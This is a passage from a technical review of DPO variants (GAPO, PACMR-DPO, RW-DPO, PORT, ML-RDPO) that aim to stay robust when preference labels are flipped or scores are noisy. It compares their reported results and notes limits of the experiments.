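| 20% | 62.9 | 64.2 | 64.9 | 54.3 | 49.2 | 58.3 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 62.7 | 62.8 | 54.3 | 48.3 | 56.6 |
| 40% | 57.0 | 58.8 | 59.8 | 52.0 | 44.9 | 52.0 |

Length-dependent flips were far more harmful than random ones. With 10% of labels flipped, DPO lost 1.0 point when the flips were random and 11.6 points when they depended on length. At flip rates of 20% and above, Dr.DPO scored below both plain DPO and chance, so it had learned to prefer the wrong response more often than the right one. This may be because a consistent bias is easy to learn, and a model that has learned it assigns low probability to the correct labels. GAPO was more robust, but at a flip rate of 40% it only matched DPO, and both were close to chance.

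Part of GAPO's lead under random flips was already there on clean labels. As random flips rose from 0% to 40%, its accuracy fell by 7.0 points, slightly more than DPO's 6.3. The same is true of its lead on generated text. When Cho and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback with 20% random flips, GAPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 27.8%, compared with 27.4% for Dr.DPO and 25.1% for SimPO. On the original labels, GAPO had reached 35.7% and SimPO 32.1%, so GAPO's win rate fell slightly more than SimPO's. With flips, GAPO's lead over Dr.DPO was larger in raw win rate, at 29.9% against 23.3%.

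On clean data, GAPO scored well above DPO, which reached 26.8% with the same Mistral model, but SimPO's loss accounts for more than half of the difference. Each GAPO step takes about twice as long as a SimPO step. Training with SimPO for two epochs takes a similar time to training with GAPO, and it reached 33.0%.

The weights only partly separate flipped pairs from clean ones. When 20% of pairs were randomly flipped, those pairs had on average 16.9% less weight by the end of the first epoch. This reduced their share of the total weight from 20% to about 17%. Among the fifth of pairs with the lowest weights, 30.1% were flipped, so most of the pairs GAPO weighted least had correct labels.

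### PACMR-DPO: weights from a consistency check

Qu and colleagues train a small network to choose the weights. Their method, PACMR-DPO, multiplies each pair's DPO loss by

σ(a · h + b)

The network computes a and b from the gap between the pair's two implicit rewards and from their sum. It can therefore learn, for example, to give less weight to pairs on which the model strongly disagrees with the label.

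Training such a network usually requires some pairs with reliable labels. PACMR-DPO replaces them with a consistency check. It first makes a trial update of the language model with the current weights. It then translates the prompts from a set of pairs into Chinese and back into English, which changes the wording but should keep the meaning. If the updated model is at least 60% confident in one response under the original prompt, it should prefer the same response under the reworded one. The method raises the weights of training pairs whose updates would improve this consistency, lowers the others and then makes the real update.

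A consistent model can still be wrong. One that always prefers the shorter response would pass the check perfectly, because rewording the prompt leaves the responses unchanged. Flipping labels according to response length would test this, but the experiments flip them only at random.

Qu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B for one epoch on Reddit summaries and Anthropic dialogues. GPT-5.1 then compared each model's answers with DPO's on 800 prompts. The table gives tie-adjusted win rates over DPO, calculated from the published scores. One column shows a simple alternative that uses ρ, the model's own probability for the label, as the weight. The last column shows the share of the total weight that the network gave to flipped pairs.

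| Task and share flipped | rDPO (%) | Dr.DPO (%) | Weight of ρ (%) | PACMR-DPO (%) | Flipped share of PACMR-DPO's weight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 20% | 66.4 | 72.2 | 72.1 | 73.8 | 10.4 |
| Summaries, 30% | 70.7 | 75.9 | 76.5 | 76.3 | 19.6 |
| Summaries, 40% | 70.6 | 68.3 | 68.3 | 74.8 | 32.8 |
| Dialogue, 20% | 62.6 | 70.1 | 72.5 | 72.4 | 15.3 |
| Dialogue, 30% | 66.3 | 72.0 | 74.7 | 80.4 | 24.1 |
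| Dialogue, 40% | 61.1 | 61.8 | 60.0 | 62.0 | 39.0 |

The gains over DPO are large, but the simple weight achieves most of them. Treating ρ as a constant multiplier makes the sample weight ρ(1 − ρ), which is 0.10 at both h = 2 and h = −2. In the earlier example, where flips had 65% of DPO's total weight, this would bring their share back to 20%. The learned network is clearly better than the simple weight in two of the six rows, summaries at 40% and dialogue at 30%.

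The network recognises flipped labels less well as they become more common. On summaries, clean pairs had an average weight 0.38 higher than flipped ones at a flip rate of 20%, but only 0.15 higher at 40%. On dialogue, the difference fell from 0.15 to 0.02. For dialogue at the 40% flip rate, the network had learned almost nothing about which labels were wrong, and PACMR-DPO won outright on 40.6% of prompts, compared with 41.4% for rDPO, although it also lost on fewer.

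The consistency check probably didn't cause this failure. Qu and colleagues trained a version of the network with clean labels in place of the check, and its tie-adjusted win rate on dialogue at 40% was 61.4%, no better than with the check. The implicit rewards may not contain enough information to separate the two groups after one epoch. The evaluation also has no language model trained on clean labels, so we can't tell how much of the damage from flips any of these methods repaired.

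### RW-DPO: a reliability weight for every pair

The newest of the three methods can reverse a label as well as reduce its weight. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each pair a reliability w between 0 and 1 and model the probability of the recorded label as

w · ρ + (1 − w) · (1 − ρ)

At w = 1 the loss for the pair is the DPO loss. At w = 0.5 the pair has no effect, and at w = 0 the loss treats the label as reversed. Differentiating the negative logarithm of this probability gives a sample weight of

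(2w − 1) · ρ(1 − ρ) / [w · ρ + (1 − w) · (1 − ρ)]

A modest drop in w greatly reduces the sample weight of a pair that the model ranks opposite to its label. At h = −2, the weight is 0.88 with w = 1 but 0.17 with w = 0.75.

RW-DPO starts from a model trained with ordinary DPO, then alternates between updating the reliabilities w and updating the model. It divides each gap h by a robust estimate of the spread of h across the dataset. A penalty on low reliabilities keeps w at exactly 1 unless the scaled gap is below a negative cut-off, which was −0.85 in the language-model experiment. With that setting, scaled gaps of −1, −2 and −3 give reliabilities of 0.91, 0.66 and 0.60 after the first pass.

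Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on what any such method can detect. Suppose someone knows the true reward gap d for a pair and sees one label, which is equally likely to be intact or reversed. Their best guess about whether it was reversed will be wrong with probability 1 / (1 + e^|d|). If the gaps in the shared example are 2 for the clear pair and 0.33 for the near tie, the error rates are 12% and 42%. Detecting every flip in a dataset of n pairs requires gaps of around log n, which is almost 10 for 20,000 pairs. Flips among near ties are therefore mostly undetectable from the labels, however good the model is.

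The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B for two epochs on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs, with some preference labels flipped at random. A Skywork reward model compared the trained model's answers with those of a DPO model trained on the same pairs without the added flips. A win rate of 50% therefore means the method fully made up for the flips. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

| Method | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% |
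|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| rDPO, given the true flip rate | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| cDPO, given the true flip rate | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

RW-DPO beat clean-label DPO at every flip rate, and its win rate didn't fall as more labels were flipped. PLC-DPO, which mixes the losses for correct, flipped and tied labels according to each pair's gap, did equally well on average.

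Limiting the influence of pairs that contradict the model probably improves training in general, perhaps because UltraFeedback already contains errors and near ties. That would explain this result better than finding the flipped pairs, which can't account for most of it. RW-DPO lowered the reliability of only 30% to 31% of flipped pairs, and also of 11% to 13% of clean ones. At a flip rate of 30%, the average reliability of flipped pairs was still about 0.91. PLC-DPO was no more likely to correct a flipped pair than a clean one, yet it had the same win rate. Both methods also beat DPO when no flips were added. The experiments by Qu and colleagues with a simple weight of ρ also support the general explanation.

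RW-DPO's sample weights are also not very informative until the model has been trained. After one epoch, between 17% and 42% of the pairs it marked as doubtful were actually flipped, depending on the setting. A second epoch raised this to between 24% and 50%. Its accuracy at ranking clean pairs fell slightly while its win rate rose.

Luo and colleagues tested structured flips only in simulations with a linear reward. When flips depended on a feature unrelated to true quality, DPO's learned direction was off by an average of 0.59 radians, compared with 0.15 when the labels were correct. RW-DPO reduced this only to 0.57. A measure that also includes the size of the reward gaps improved much more, from 0.67 to 0.53. RW-DPO therefore partly restored the strength of the preferences but left nearly all of the bias. In a more favourable simulation, where only pairs with very large gaps were flipped,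 RW-DPO found 95% of the flips and wrongly marked 0.8% of clean pairs.

Zhu and colleagues' method, PORT, weights individual tokens instead of pairs. It reduces the weight at positions where the rejected response's token ranks higher in probability than the preferred response's token. At a 40% noise level on Anthropic's data, the model trained with PORT had a safety rate of 0.53, compared with 0.38 for DPO, when labels were flipped at random. When pairs with small reward gaps were more likely to be flipped, the rates were 0.49 for PORT and 0.38 for DPO.

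### Errors in the scores

Grade weights should help most when noise is concentrated on pairs with small gaps, but GAPO, PACMR-DPO and RW-DPO don't use scores or strength ratings, so their experiments don't show whether a grade would identify wrong labels better than the model's own rewards do. Luo and colleagues' guarantees cover only labels that are either intact or reversed. They leave "graded reliability", where a label is right with some intermediate probability, to future work. A soft label is an estimate of that probability, so it could supply a starting value for w, particularly on near ties, where the model's rewards are least informative.

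A fair test of grade weights would require realistic errors. Flipping labels at random without changing the size of the score gap removes any link between grades and mistakes, so weights based on the grades could not single out the wrong labels. A real judge's mistakes affect the label and the grade together. The DPO-PoP experiments came closer to realistic noise by making errors more likely between preferences of similar strength, but those errors affected only the judgement of which preference was stronger.

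Viano and colleagues address wrong scores directly. They report guarantees and experiments in which their losses are robust to inaccurate score gaps, provided that the errors are not too large. Robustness depends on how far the loss relies on the scores. ML-RDPO, which adds a squared distance to the DPO loss, has a sample weight of

(1 − ρ) + (g − h) / V

where g is the score gap and V is the assumed variance of its errors. For a flipped pair with a recorded gap of 6 and h = −2, the weight is 8.9 at V = 1, ten times DPO's 0.88. At V = 100 it is 0.96, and the scores hardly matter. Developers may not know how accurate their scores are, so they have to tune V.

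The derivation of ML-RDPO assumes that score gaps are normally distributed around the true gap and that, for a given pair of responses, their errors are independent of the preference label. The second assumption fails for UltraFeedback when its labels come from the scores, because a GPT-4 scoring error that reverses the gap also flips the label. The squared term can't correct the wrong label and pushes the model further towards it.

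The guarantees use the mean squared difference between true and recorded gaps as the measure of score quality. This measure does not distinguish random errors from a consistent bias. A judge that adds two points to every long answer and a judge whose gaps are randomly two points too high or too low both have a mean squared error of 4 on pairs of one long and one short answer. Random errors largely average out over many similar pairs, but a model can learn the first judge's bias toward long answers.
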